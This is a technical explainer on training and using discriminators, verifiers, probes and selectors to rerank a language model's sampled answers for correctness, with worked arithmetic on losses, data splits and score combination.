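Recognising machine text is also easier than recognising false answers. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, trained a detector on answers inserted into news articles. It separated human from machine answers with 83% accuracy, but true from false machine answers with only 71%. Always guessing the more common class would score 51% on the second task. Some of the detector's success on that task came from length, since false answers tended to be longer. On false answers of up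 to ten words, accuracy was 62%. The models are old, but the remedy is still to take both the correct and the wrong answers from the generator.

### Which questions to train on

The usual approach is to sample answers to many questions and label them all. Gekhman and colleagues point out that the correct answers then come mostly from questions the generator usually gets right, and the wrong ones mostly from questions it usually gets wrong. A probe can do well by detecting which kind of question it is given. That signal is the same for every candidate answer to a question, so it can't help choose between them.

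Their "knowledge-aware" rule is to train only on questions that the generator answers correctly with greedy decoding. The greedy answer is the correct example. For the wrong example, they drew 200 samples at temperature 2 and picked an incorrect answer at random. Training only on these questions makes it likely that the activations contain information about which answer is true. When the generator has never learned a fact, its activations hold no such information, and the probe can fit the label only by memorising it. Memorising is easy for a probe with thousands of weights and a few thousand examples, but it doesn't help with new questions.

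The objection to this rule is that it removes from training every question whose greedy answer is wrong, and those are the only questions where reranking can improve on the greedy answer. The correct example is also always the greedy answer, while the wrong one is a high-temperature sample, so the correct answer is nearly always the more probable one. This creates a new shortcut, because a probe could learn to prefer probable answers, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

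The probe evidently learned more than that, because it ranked Volvo above BMW in the bus example and did slightly better than greedy decoding overall. But Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the risks of other training sets occur in practice.

A reasonable compromise is to train mostly on questions the generator answers correctly and add some where the greedy answer is wrong but a sampled answer is right. Davidson and colleagues' findings suggest that such questions can be informative, since models can verify some facts before they can produce them. In these questions the wrong answer is often the more probable one, so the discriminator can't rely on picking the more probable answer. Questions with only a few possible answers are poor additions, because a correct sample may be a lucky guess.

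### Balance and leakage

With 60 wrong answers for every correct one, a discriminator that rejects every answer is 98% accurate. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by using one correct and one wrong answer per question. Balancing the dataset only as a whole isn't enough. If one question has 18 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, and another has the reverse, the discriminator can predict most labels from the question alone. The correct and wrong answers to each question should therefore have equal total weight.

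Training on several different wrong answers per question shows the discriminator more kinds of error. But answers to the same question all depend on the same fact, so adding one helps less than adding an answer to a new question. Adding new questions also has diminishing returns. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did almost as well with 1,000 questions as with 2,000.

All answers to a question must go into the same split, or the discriminator can memorise the fact in training and recall it in the test. Rephrased and reversed questions must also stay together, since "Who is Umberto I of Italy married to?" and "Who is Margherita of Savoy married to?" test knowledge of the same marriage. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set and, for relations such as marriage, made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. When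 questions come from documents, all questions from one document should go into the same split, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

Repeated answers can also give away the label. If "Columbia Records" is usually correct in the training data, a discriminator may score it highly whatever the question. Training a second classifier on the answers alone shows how much this pattern contributes to the discriminator's accuracy. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing detectors with naive classifiers of this kind and testing the detectors on a dataset they weren't trained on.

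### When the generator changes

A new generator makes different mistakes. A probe trained for the old one must be retrained, because its inputs are the old model's activations, but a discriminator that reads only text may still work. Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and it improved existing methods in 120 of 126 settings that covered many other models. By contrast, Mittal and Mittal found that the ranking of detectors that need no training nearly reversed between two small models. But each model gave only 5 to 12 correct answers, so chance could explain the reversal.

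The safe course is to sample the new generator's answers to a few hundred questions, label them, test the old discriminator on them, and retrain it if its selection accuracy has fallen. Reference answers about facts that change over time need updating at the same time.

### A plan for 2,000 questions

You can start by grouping questions that depend on the same fact, then divide the groups into about 1,200 training, 400 development and 400 test questions. For each question, you then generate the greedy answer and 20 samples at temperature 1, which makes 40,000 samples. If merging duplicates leaves six distinct answers per question, there are 12,000 to label.

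Answers that match a reference or alias count as correct, and a judge from another model family labels the rest. For example, these two steps might accept 1,500 answers and reject 10,500. Two people then check 150 from each group. If they find 6 wrong answers among the accepted and 3 correct ones among the rejected, scaling up gives 60 false acceptances and 210 false rejections. This means 96% of the accepted answers are correct, but only 87% of all correct answers were accepted. The error rate is lower among rejected answers but produces more errors because that group is seven times as large, so the first change to the judge's prompt should be to make it less strict.

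Suppose also that the greedy answer is right on 36% of questions and coverage is 60%. The training questions then divide as follows.

| Training questions | Number | Correct example | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer right | 432 | Greedy answer | Up to three wrong samples |
| Greedy answer wrong, a sample right | 288 | Correct sample | Greedy answer and up to two wrong samples |
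| No correct answer generated | 480 | None | None (leave out) |

If a question in the top row has no wrong samples, it needs more samples, drawn at a higher temperature. Reference answers should not be added to the bottom row to make its questions usable, because they would bring back the difference between human and machine text. This leaves 720 questions with up to 2,880 examples. When a question has three wrong answers, each should get a third of the correct answer's weight.

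One way to test the objection to the knowledge-aware rule is to train one discriminator on the 432 questions in the top row and another on 432 drawn from both usable rows. The two can then be compared on the development set, with separate results for the roughly 96 questions where the greedy answer is wrong but a sample is right. Each selection accuracy on those questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a small difference could be due to chance.

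## Choosing and training the discriminator

Discriminators trained on the same labelled answers can range from a single layer of weights to a full language model. The training loss determines whether the score is the probability that an answer is correct or only a way to rank the candidates.

### What a discriminator reads and returns

An encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes the question and one answer as a single text. Each token's representation can draw on all the tokens before and after it, and a small output layer turns the result into a score. Encoders usually have a few hundred million parameters, so they take little compute to run. But a model that small can't store many facts, so the discriminator probably works better when its input includes evidence.

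A language model can also serve as the discriminator if the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary is replaced with one that outputs a single number. The model then scores the question and answer together without generating text. Because it reads from left to right, it can process the question once and reuse the result for every candidate. An encoder has to process the question again for each candidate, since its representation of the question depends on the answer.

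A linear probe takes the generator's own activations as input, so it adds almost no computation if the program saves them while sampling.

A generative verifier keeps the language model's normal output. The score is the probability of the token "Yes" when the model is prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. The model can also write out its reasoning before the verdict.

A selector reads the question and all the candidates at once, and writes the number of the one it picks.

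The table compares how many tokens the discriminators use for a 100-token question with six distinct answers of five tokens each. It assumes 10 tokens of instructions for models that generate text, and 500 tokens of reasoning for those that reason. For comparison, generating 40 samples for such a question takes about 300 tokens.

| Discriminator | Reads | Returns | Tokens for six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
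| Encoder | Question and one answer | Score | 630 |
| Language model with scalar output | Question and one answer | Score | 130 |
| Linear probe | Generator's activations | Score | None, if saved |
| Generative verifier, no reasoning | Question and one answer | Probability of "Yes" | 190 |
| Generative verifier with reasoning | Question and one answer | Reasoning, then probability of "Yes" | 3,190 |
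| Selector with reasoning | Question and all answers | Reasoning, then a number | 640 |

The computation per token is roughly proportional to the size of the model. An encoder with 300 million parameters therefore uses about a sixth of the computation of a 9-billion-parameter language model here, even though it processes almost five times as many tokens.

### Three losses

Let $s$ be the discriminator's raw score for an answer, and let $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ be the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

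Binary cross-entropy looks at one answer at a time. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$L_{\text{single}} = -y \log \sigma(s) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s)).$$

Minimizing the cross-entropy loss trains the discriminator to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose the discriminator cannot distinguish between the answers in a group, and a share $\pi$ of them are correct. If it gives them all the probability $p$, its average loss is $-\pi \log p - (1-\pi)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p = \pi$.

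The pairwise logistic loss compares a correct answer, with score $s_+$, and a wrong answer to the same question, with score $s_-$:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s_+ - s_-).$$

The pairwise ranking loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which a contestant with score $s_i$ beats one with score $s_j$ with probability $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard loss for reward models, which learn to score responses from human preferences.

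The softmax loss compares all the candidates for a question together. If $C$ is the set of correct ones,

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in C} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

With one correct and one wrong candidate, this is the same as the pairwise loss.

Adding a constant to every score for a question shows how the losses differ. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and two wrong answers score 0 and −1, and then all three scores rise by 3.

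| Loss | Scores 1, 0, −1 | Scores 4, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy, average of three answers | 0.44 | 1.73 |
| Pairwise, average of two pairs | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Softmax | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Cross-entropy heavily penalises the higher scores because they give the wrong answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88. The other two losses don't change. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that a constant added to every candidate's score cancels from pairwise probabilities and also from the Plackett–Luce model, which ranks a longer list through a series of softmax choices. These losses therefore determine the order of the candidates for one question, but not the level of their scores.

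The softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1, even when every candidate is wrong. They are the candidates' probabilities of being correct only if we assume that exactly one candidate is correct.

Ranking the candidates is enough to choose one, but a program that must also decline when no candidate looks right needs the probability that each is correct. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used the pairwise loss with a small penalty on the square of each score, which keeps the scores centred near zero. But the training data excluded problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, so nothing in the training pushes scores down when a pool has no correct answer.

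Even the probability from a discriminator trained with cross-entropy depends on the share of correct answers in its training data. If half of the training answers are correct but only one in seven candidates is correct in use, the odds implied by each score should be divided by six. A score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of 4 to 6, or a probability of 0.40.

### Which loss selects better answers

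The main argument for the pairwise loss is that, unlike cross-entropy, it does not reward the discriminator for recognising easy questions. Balancing the correct and wrong answers within each question removes most of that reward from cross-entropy, so the pairwise loss should have less of an advantage on balanced data.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mathematically compares fitting the values of answers directly with fitting the differences in value between answers to the same question. The analysis assumes that an answer's value is $f(q,a) + b(q)$, where $b(q)$ depends only on the question. A model that fits the values directly makes errors if it can't represent $b(q)$. Fitting the differences removes $b(q)$, but it can make the estimates noisier, particularly when a question's sampled answers rarely differ in value. For linear scorers, neither approach is always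 better.

They also tested linear scorers on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, using 800 training prompts and numerical ratings from three reward models. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, fitting differences significantly reduced regret, which is the average rating lost by not choosing the best response. With 512 responses, regret fell by 10–24%, depending on the reward model. Few factual datasets have 64 distinct answers per question. The experiment also used squared errors on ratings instead of right-or-wrong labels, so it is only indirect evidence for the losses above.

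*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared losses for training a small scorer on right-or-wrong labels. The researchers trained the same scorer on competition maths problems with each loss and averaged its final accuracy over three generators and three pool sizes. Cross-entropy reached 57.5%, the pairwise loss 57.0% and a softmax loss 55.1%. With only 500 test problems, the difference between the top two could easily be chance. Cross-entropy is a sensible default, since it selects about as well as the pairwise loss and also gives a probability that an answer is right.

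### The 2021 recipe

Most later verifiers follow the approach of Cobbe and colleagues. They created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

They first fine-tuned the generator for two passes (epochs) through 7,500 training problems. Longer training kept improving the accuracy of a single attempt, but the share of problems solved by at least one of 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, because the model became overconfident and its solutions became less varied. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator at a temperature of 0.7, about 750,000 in all, and labeled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer.

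The verifier started as a copy of the generator. Its scalar output was the score of one special token, scaled and shifted by two learned numbers. The researchers trained it for one epoch with squared error; using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference. Squared error is also lowest when the output equals the share of correct answers, so this output is a probability too.

The verifier made a prediction after every token of the solution, not just at the end. This version learned more slowly but became more accurate, while a verifier that scored only complete solutions soon overfitted. The researchers suggest that judging the solution throughout makes the verifier less likely to memorise final answers. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, made the complete-solution verifier similarly accurate. A factual answer of a few tokens gives the verifier little to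 judge before the end, so a single score for the complete answer should be enough.

With the full training set and 100 samples per test problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a single answer from the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers compare this gain to that from making the model 30 times larger. With small training sets the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised the correct answers before it learned anything more general. The larger verifier needed fewer training problems than the smaller one to beat fine-tuning alone.

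A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly. Another likely reason for the result is that a larger generator puts more correct solutions in the candidate pool.

The smaller model's accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then fell. The researchers attribute the drop to larger searches being more likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among several of the top solutions improved accuracy further. The best number to include was three to five out of 100 samples and about 30 out of 3,200.

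Later work still samples and labels solutions but has changed much of the rest of the method. Current models can solve such problems without being fine-tuned on them. Montgomery and colleagues took one solution from each of ten existing models for each of 32,000 maths problems. They discarded the problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, then used the pairwise loss to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a scalar output on the remaining 11,420 groups of solutions.

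This verifier chose among 32 solutions from a model about 20 times its size. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition, it raised accuracy from 51.9% for a single solution to 60.8%, but a majority vote reached 66.6%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the two methods were almost equal, at 63.9% and 63.5%. Combining the verifier's scores with the vote did better than either alone on both tests. Scoring the AIME solutions took 2% as much computation as generating them.

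### Why a language-modelling loss helps

Cobbe and colleagues also kept training the verifier to predict the text of the reference solutions, in equal proportion to its training on verdicts. They added the two losses together, and this verifier performed better than one trained on verdicts alone.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, give the clearest evidence on why this helps. They added a training stage in which models learned to rank pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. For example, they ranked answers by upvotes, and a Wikipedia page above its vandalised version. They then fine-tuned the models on smaller datasets, such as human preferences between summaries. The loss in the extra stage was

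$$L = \lambda L_{\text{rank}} + \mu L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is the pairwise loss, $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the better text of each pair, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set their weights.

| Extra training stage | Effect on later fine-tuning, compared with no extra stage |
|---|---|
| Ranking loss only | Better with few examples, eventually worse |
| Next-token loss only | About the same |
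| Both losses | Consistently better |

The researchers suspect that a model trained only to rank picks up trivial features, such as length or how common the words are, and that predicting text makes it use more of the content. All the models used both losses during fine-tuning, so the comparison concerns only the extra stage. The comparison shows how well a discriminator's training transfers to new data, not how accurate it is on the data it was trained for.

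Askell and colleagues also improved their models by adding a special token to the end of every text and reading the score there. Without the token, the model has to score a text without knowing whether it has finished, and one or two more words can reverse a statement's meaning. Factual answers have the same problem. If a question asks for a state, "New York" is right but "New York City" is wrong, and a score read at "York" is the same for both.

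None of these experiments used short factual answers. The next-token loss covers much less text in a five-token answer than in a worked solution, so the benefit may be smaller. The end token adds almost no overhead and is worth including in any case.

### Verifiers that write their verdict

A new scalar output has to be trained from scratch, whereas a language model already has some ability to write "Yes" when it is appropriate. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to write "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. Without reasoning, these verifiers did about as well as those with a scalar output, or slightly better.

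Having the verifier reason before giving its verdict made a larger difference. In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services normally cost $10 each, and the solution applied a discount to $10 instead of the $20 total. A scalar verifier scored this wrong solution 0.999, while a verifier that went through it step by step found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

To get training examples with reasoning, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to check each solution and kept only the reasoning that led to the right verdict. But a guess is right half the time, so much of the reasoning they kept was poor. Showing Gemini a reference solution with the correct answer while it wrote the reasoning improved both the examples and the resulting verifier. The verifier never saw the reference solution. At test time, it wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each solution, and the researchers averaged the 32 probabilities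 of a "Yes" verdict.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier trained this way, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems, up from 73%. The table gives results for the same kind of verifier, trained only on school maths, on harder maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| MMLU subject | Single solution | Scalar verifier | Generative verifier with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
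| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Any trained verifier gave most of the improvement over a single solution. When the generative verifier was also trained to write correct solutions, its verdicts improved on every task, although too much of this training made them worse again.

Comparisons at the same number of solutions leave out the computation used for the verifier's reasoning. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) counted the computation for both solving and verifying in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. On competition maths with Llama-3.1-8B, a generative verifier needed eight times as much computation as a majority vote to match its accuracy. Improving on the vote's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much. The verifier was more useful on the hardest problems, with relative improvements of up to 30%. As total computation increased,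 it was best to increase the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verifications per solution.

Montgomery and colleagues found much the same with stronger models. To check each of 32 AIME solutions once, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier used about 76 times as much computation as their scalar verifier, and over 50% more than generating the solutions took. Combining the scalar verifier with a vote worked better for total budgets up to slightly more than the computation needed to generate 32 solutions, and generative verification worked better only with larger budgets.

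Having the discriminator reason before it scores is probably less worthwhile for short factual answers than for maths solutions, because short answers take so few tokens to generate. In the earlier example, checking six answers with 500 tokens of reasoning each takes 3,190 tokens, while the generator could write six new answers, with reasoning of its own, in 3,130. The benefit is also less certain. A faulty maths solution often contains a visible mistake, but nothing in the answer "BMW" shows that it is wrong. Reasoning can help only if it brings up related facts, which it can also do for the generator.

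### Selectors that compare the candidates

The discriminators described so far score each answer without seeing the others. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls these pointwise and contrasts them with pairwise models, which read two answers and return the better one. Pairwise models are different from pairwise losses, which can also train pointwise discriminators. With six candidates, a pairwise model takes 15 runs to compare every pair, or five to pick a winner by knockout tournament.

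Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a selector that reads all the candidate answers together. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and 37,000 maths problems that it solved less than half the time. Each prompt listed 2 to 16 of the model's solutions to a problem, with at least one but no more than half of them correct. The selector reasoned about the solutions and wrote the number of the one it judged best. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the solution it chose was correct.

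The table shows accuracy when choosing among eight of the small model's own solutions to problems from AIME and HMMT, another maths competition.

| Selection method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 37.9% | 25.0% |
| Majority vote | 52.6% | 25.0% |
| 1.7B selector, prompted only | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| 1.7B selector, trained | 54.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B selector, prompted only | 55.4% | 38.8% |
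| Perfect selection (coverage) | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Without training, the small selector was barely better than picking a solution at random. After training, it came close to a prompted model almost five times its size. Its advantage over a majority vote is convincing only on HMMT. Each competition has just 30 problems, so the 1.6-point lead on AIME is about half a problem. The selector also improved accuracy for a stronger generator, Qwen3-8B, whose solutions it had never seen in training. It raised that model's AIME accuracy from 69.2% to 78.3%, compared with 76.7% for a majority vote.

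Short answers suit this design because six of them fit in one brief prompt and the model has to reason only once. A list that includes both "BMW" and "Volvo" might also help the selector account for both meanings of "B58", an engine and a bus. But the number of the chosen candidate is less useful than a set of scores, because it doesn't show how close the second choice was or whether any candidate was good enough. The choice may also depend on the order of the list, which one can check by shuffling the candidates and running the selector again.

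### Scoring from hidden states

Guo and colleagues went in the opposite direction and made the discriminator as small as possible. Their scorer, SWIFT, joins the generator's activations from every layer into one long vector $h_t$ for each token $t$ of the solution. Two linear functions of $h_t$ give a token score $r_t$ and, after the logistic function, a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score for the whole solution is the weighted average

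$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the discriminator has about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models it was compared with have 7 to 13 billion. On competition maths, the weights raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 57.5%. Using only four of the layers cut the number of parameters to about an eighth and hardly changed the results.

Most of the competing reward models had never been trained on these generators' solutions, so the fairest comparison is with one that the researchers fine-tuned on SWIFT's training data, which was 6,000 questions with eight solutions each. The accuracies are averages over three generators and over pools of 4, 16 and 64 solutions.

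| Task | Fine-tuned 7B reward model | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 77.8% | 80.8% |

The researchers fine-tuned only a small number of the larger model's weights, so fuller training might have narrowed the difference. Even so, a scorer this small doing as well or better suggests that the generator's activations hold information about correctness that is hard to recover from the text. All of these tasks let the generator reason at length, which gives SWIFT hundreds of tokens to average over, whereas a factual answer has only a few.

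Like any probe, SWIFT depends on the generator's activations. A version that used only the generator's token scores, which some companies provide, reached 52.8% on competition maths.

### Starting with 720 training questions

The plan for 2,000 questions left 720 usable training questions with up to 2,880 labelled answers. With so little data, a linear probe on one layer is the natural first choice when the generator's activations are available. The probe has about 4,000 weights for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas SWIFT on all layers would have nearly 100 weights for every labelled answer. Training the probe takes minutes, so it is easy to use the 400 development questions to compare several layers, and to compare cross-entropy with the pairwise loss.

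If the activations aren't available, or the probe selects badly, the next option is to fine-tune a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. Its existing "Yes" and "No" outputs start with more relevant knowledge than a new scalar output would, which matters most when examples are scarce. If the model has more factual knowledge than the generator, it can also use facts that no probe could find in the generator's activations. A verifier or selector that reasons is worth adding only if it does better than the generator would with the same number of extra reasoning tokens.

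## Combining the discriminator's score with the generator's probability

After training, each candidate has a generator probability $p$ and a discriminator score $D$, which many rerankers multiply together. If $D$ is the probability that a human wrote the text, the theory supports multiplying $p$ by the odds $D/(1-D)$ rather than by $D$. If $D$ is the probability that the answer is correct, multiplying it by $p$ can make the choice worse.

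### When the discriminator recognises human text

Suppose half of a discriminator's training texts come from people and half from the generator. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that a person writes text $a$, and $P_\theta(a)$ the probability that the generator does. By Bayes' rule, an ideal discriminator gives the text this probability of being human:

$$D(a) = \frac{P(a)}{P(a) + P_\theta(a)}.$$

Solving for $P(a)$ gives

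$$P(a) = P_\theta(a)\,\frac{D(a)}{1 - D(a)}.$$

The odds $D/(1-D)$ equal the probability that a person writes the text divided by the probability that the generator does. Multiplying the generator's probability by these odds therefore gives the human probability.

Ranking by $D$ alone favours texts that the generator writes less often than people do, even if people rarely write them. If people write one text with probability 0.05 and the generator writes it with probability 0.10, $D$ is 0.33. If people write a second text with probability 0.0009 and the generator writes it with probability 0.0001, $D$ is 0.90. The second text ranks higher, although people write it far less often than the first.

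Askell and colleagues tested this with a discriminator trained to predict, token by token, whether a human had written a text. A third of the training texts were entirely human, a third came entirely from a 13-billion-parameter language model, and a third switched from human to model text partway through. They then drew 100 samples for each prompt in Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Ranking the samples by the discriminator's average score worked much worse than ranking them by the language model's average log-probability, but combining the two with the formula above did better than the language model alone.

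They also found that larger discriminators were more accurate overall but less accurate just after the switch from human to model text. This suggests that larger discriminators may do worse on short factual answers, which consist of a few model-written tokens right after a human-written question.

Even a perfect version of this method recovers what people are likely to write, which may be false. Suppose 60% of people answer a question with a misconception and 30% with the truth, while the generator gives these answers with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40. The formula corrects the generator's probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, widening the misconception's lead.

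### When the discriminator estimates correctness

Let $D$ be the probability that an answer is correct, given all the information available to the program, including $p$. No rule that uses the same information can beat choosing the candidate with the highest $D$. Multiplying $D$ by $p$ cannot improve this choice and can make it worse. For example, if two candidates have $D$ of 0.60 and 0.50 and $p$ of 0.10 and 0.40, the product is higher for the second, and choosing it lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 50%.

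A calibrated score is not enough to support the argument. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* that a score can be perfectly calibrated even if it reflects only how hard each question is. Such a score does not distinguish between answers to the same question.

Real discriminators leave things out too. One that reads only text doesn't have $p$ as an input, and one trained on 720 questions won't have learned to use all of its inputs well. The generator probability can then add something. Bayes' rule shows what:

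$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{correct} \mid D, p) = \text{logit}\,D + \log\frac{f(p \mid \text{correct}, D)}{f(p \mid \text{wrong}, D)}.$$

Here $\text{logit}\,D$ is the log odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, and $f$ is how common that value of $p$ is among correct or wrong answers with the same $D$. Suppose that among answers the discriminator scores 0.60, about 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones have a generator probability $p$ near 0.20. A $p$ near 0.20 then triples the odds that an answer is correct, from 1.5 to 4.5, which raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.82. Multiplying the odds by $p$ instead would lower them to 0.3, a probability of 0.23.

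So the effect of $p$ depends on the ratio of how often correct answers have that value of $p$ to how often wrong answers do. If $D$ already takes full account of $p$, this ratio is 1 and $p$ has no further effect.

### A weighted sum

The simplest practical rule adds the two scores on a logarithmic scale and returns the candidate with the highest

$$\log p + \lambda\,\text{logit}\,D.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the ranking depends only on the generator's probability, and as $\lambda$ grows the discriminator's score has more influence. If $D$ is calibrated and the ratio in the previous formula is proportional to $p^{\beta}$, then $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Using $\lambda = 1$ therefore means assuming that, other things being equal, an answer ten times as probable has ten times the odds of being correct, while $\lambda = 4$ means assuming it has only 1.8 times the odds.

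The table gives the combined score of four answers to one question for several values of $\lambda$.

| Answer | $p$ | $D$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.12 | −1.54 | −4.08 | −7.47 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.41 | −1.20 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.70 | −2.57 | −2.15 | 0.39 | 3.78 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.75 | −4.06 | −3.51 | −0.21 | 4.18 |

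The first answer has the highest probability, and the fourth has the highest discriminator score. At $\lambda = 1$, which means multiplying $p$ by the odds of $D$, the second answer has the highest combined score. The top answer changes from the first to the second at a $\lambda$ of about 0.73, to the third at 3.14 and to the fourth at 6.40. The first threshold is the difference in $\log p$ between the first two answers, 0.916, divided by their difference in $\text{logit}\,D$, 1.253.

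Multiplying $p$ by $D$ instead of by its odds changes the result. The products are 0.15, 0.12, 0.035 and 0.0075, so the first answer ranks highest. The plain product gives the discriminator less influence because the fourth answer's $D$ is only 2.5 times the first's, while its odds are 7 times as high.

The four scores add up to 2.35. If only one of these answers can be correct, their true probabilities can't total more than 1, so the discriminator must be overrating some of them. This often happens when a discriminator scores each answer separately, and it's one reason to tune $\lambda$ instead of trusting $D$ outright. A smaller $\lambda$ corrects the common fault of exaggerated scores, where every logit is too large by the same factor. Another common fault is that the odds are all too high by the same factor because correct answers were more common in training. This adds the same constant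 to every candidate's score, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Tuning $\lambda$ requires questions the discriminator wasn't trained on. Its scores are more accurate on its training questions, so the best $\lambda$ would come out too high. A grid such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, plus the discriminator alone, is fine enough for a few hundred questions. Limiting $D$ to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 also helps, since a score that rounds to 0 or 1 has an infinite logit.

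A small difference in accuracy between two values of $\lambda$ is weak evidence that one is better. Suppose that, on 400 development questions, changing $\lambda$ from 2 to 4 corrects 12 answers and spoils 8. The net gain is four questions, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ questions. If several neighbouring values do about equally well, one from the middle of the range is the safest choice.

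In *Lever*, Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023) give evidence that the two scores can complement each other. They had Codex, an OpenAI model, write programs to answer questions, and trained a much smaller verifier to judge each program and its output. They ranked the programs by the plain product $p \times D$. When they sorted the sampled programs by score, the verifier was good at finding obvious mistakes, but on three of the four datasets it was poorly calibrated among the top-ranked programs. The generator's probability was generally better there, and the product did best on all four. The comparison pools programs from different questions, so part of this may reflect which questions were easy.

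### Logistic regression with more features

A weighted sum has only one adjustable number. Logistic regression can fit several:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{correct}) = b_0 + b_1\,\text{logit}\,D + b_2 \log p + b_3 n + b_4 \log f,$$

where $n$ is the answer's length in tokens and $f$ is now its share of the samples. The result is a probability, so the program can also use it to decide when to decline. Other scores can go in as well, such as the probability of the question given the answer, which is known as noisy-channel scoring.

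With $b_3$ and $b_4$ set to zero and $b_2$ positive, the regression ranks candidates in the same order as the weighted sum with $\lambda = b_1/b_2$. But the regression can make $b_2$ zero or negative. It should be near zero if the discriminator's score already makes good use of $p$. A negative value would mean that the discriminator scores probable answers too high, which could happen with a probe whose correct training examples were all greedy answers. The weighted sum can't correct this because its coefficient on $\log p$ is fixed at 1.

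Agreement among samples, one of the extra features, is a modest clue to whether an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation was positive in every case but never above 0.6. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

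An answer's length can strongly predict whether it is correct, sometimes for trivial reasons. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the model's hidden states chose among four sampled answers to each question. On 39 questions with both correct and wrong samples, it picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, was right 35 times. The probe may have learned little beyond those features. Fitting the regression with and without $\text{logit}\,D$ is an easy way to check whether a discriminator has the same problem.

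The regression needs enough labelled questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined the scores of 33 reward models and language-model judges. When they fitted the weights with the labels of every test answer, accuracy was up to 11.2 points higher than with a plain average of the scores. When they used only 1% of the labels, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average. This is an extreme case, because 1% was only 5 to 10 questions and they had 33 scores instead of four. With 400 development questions, four features should be manageable, but accuracy must still be estimated on questions not used in the fit.

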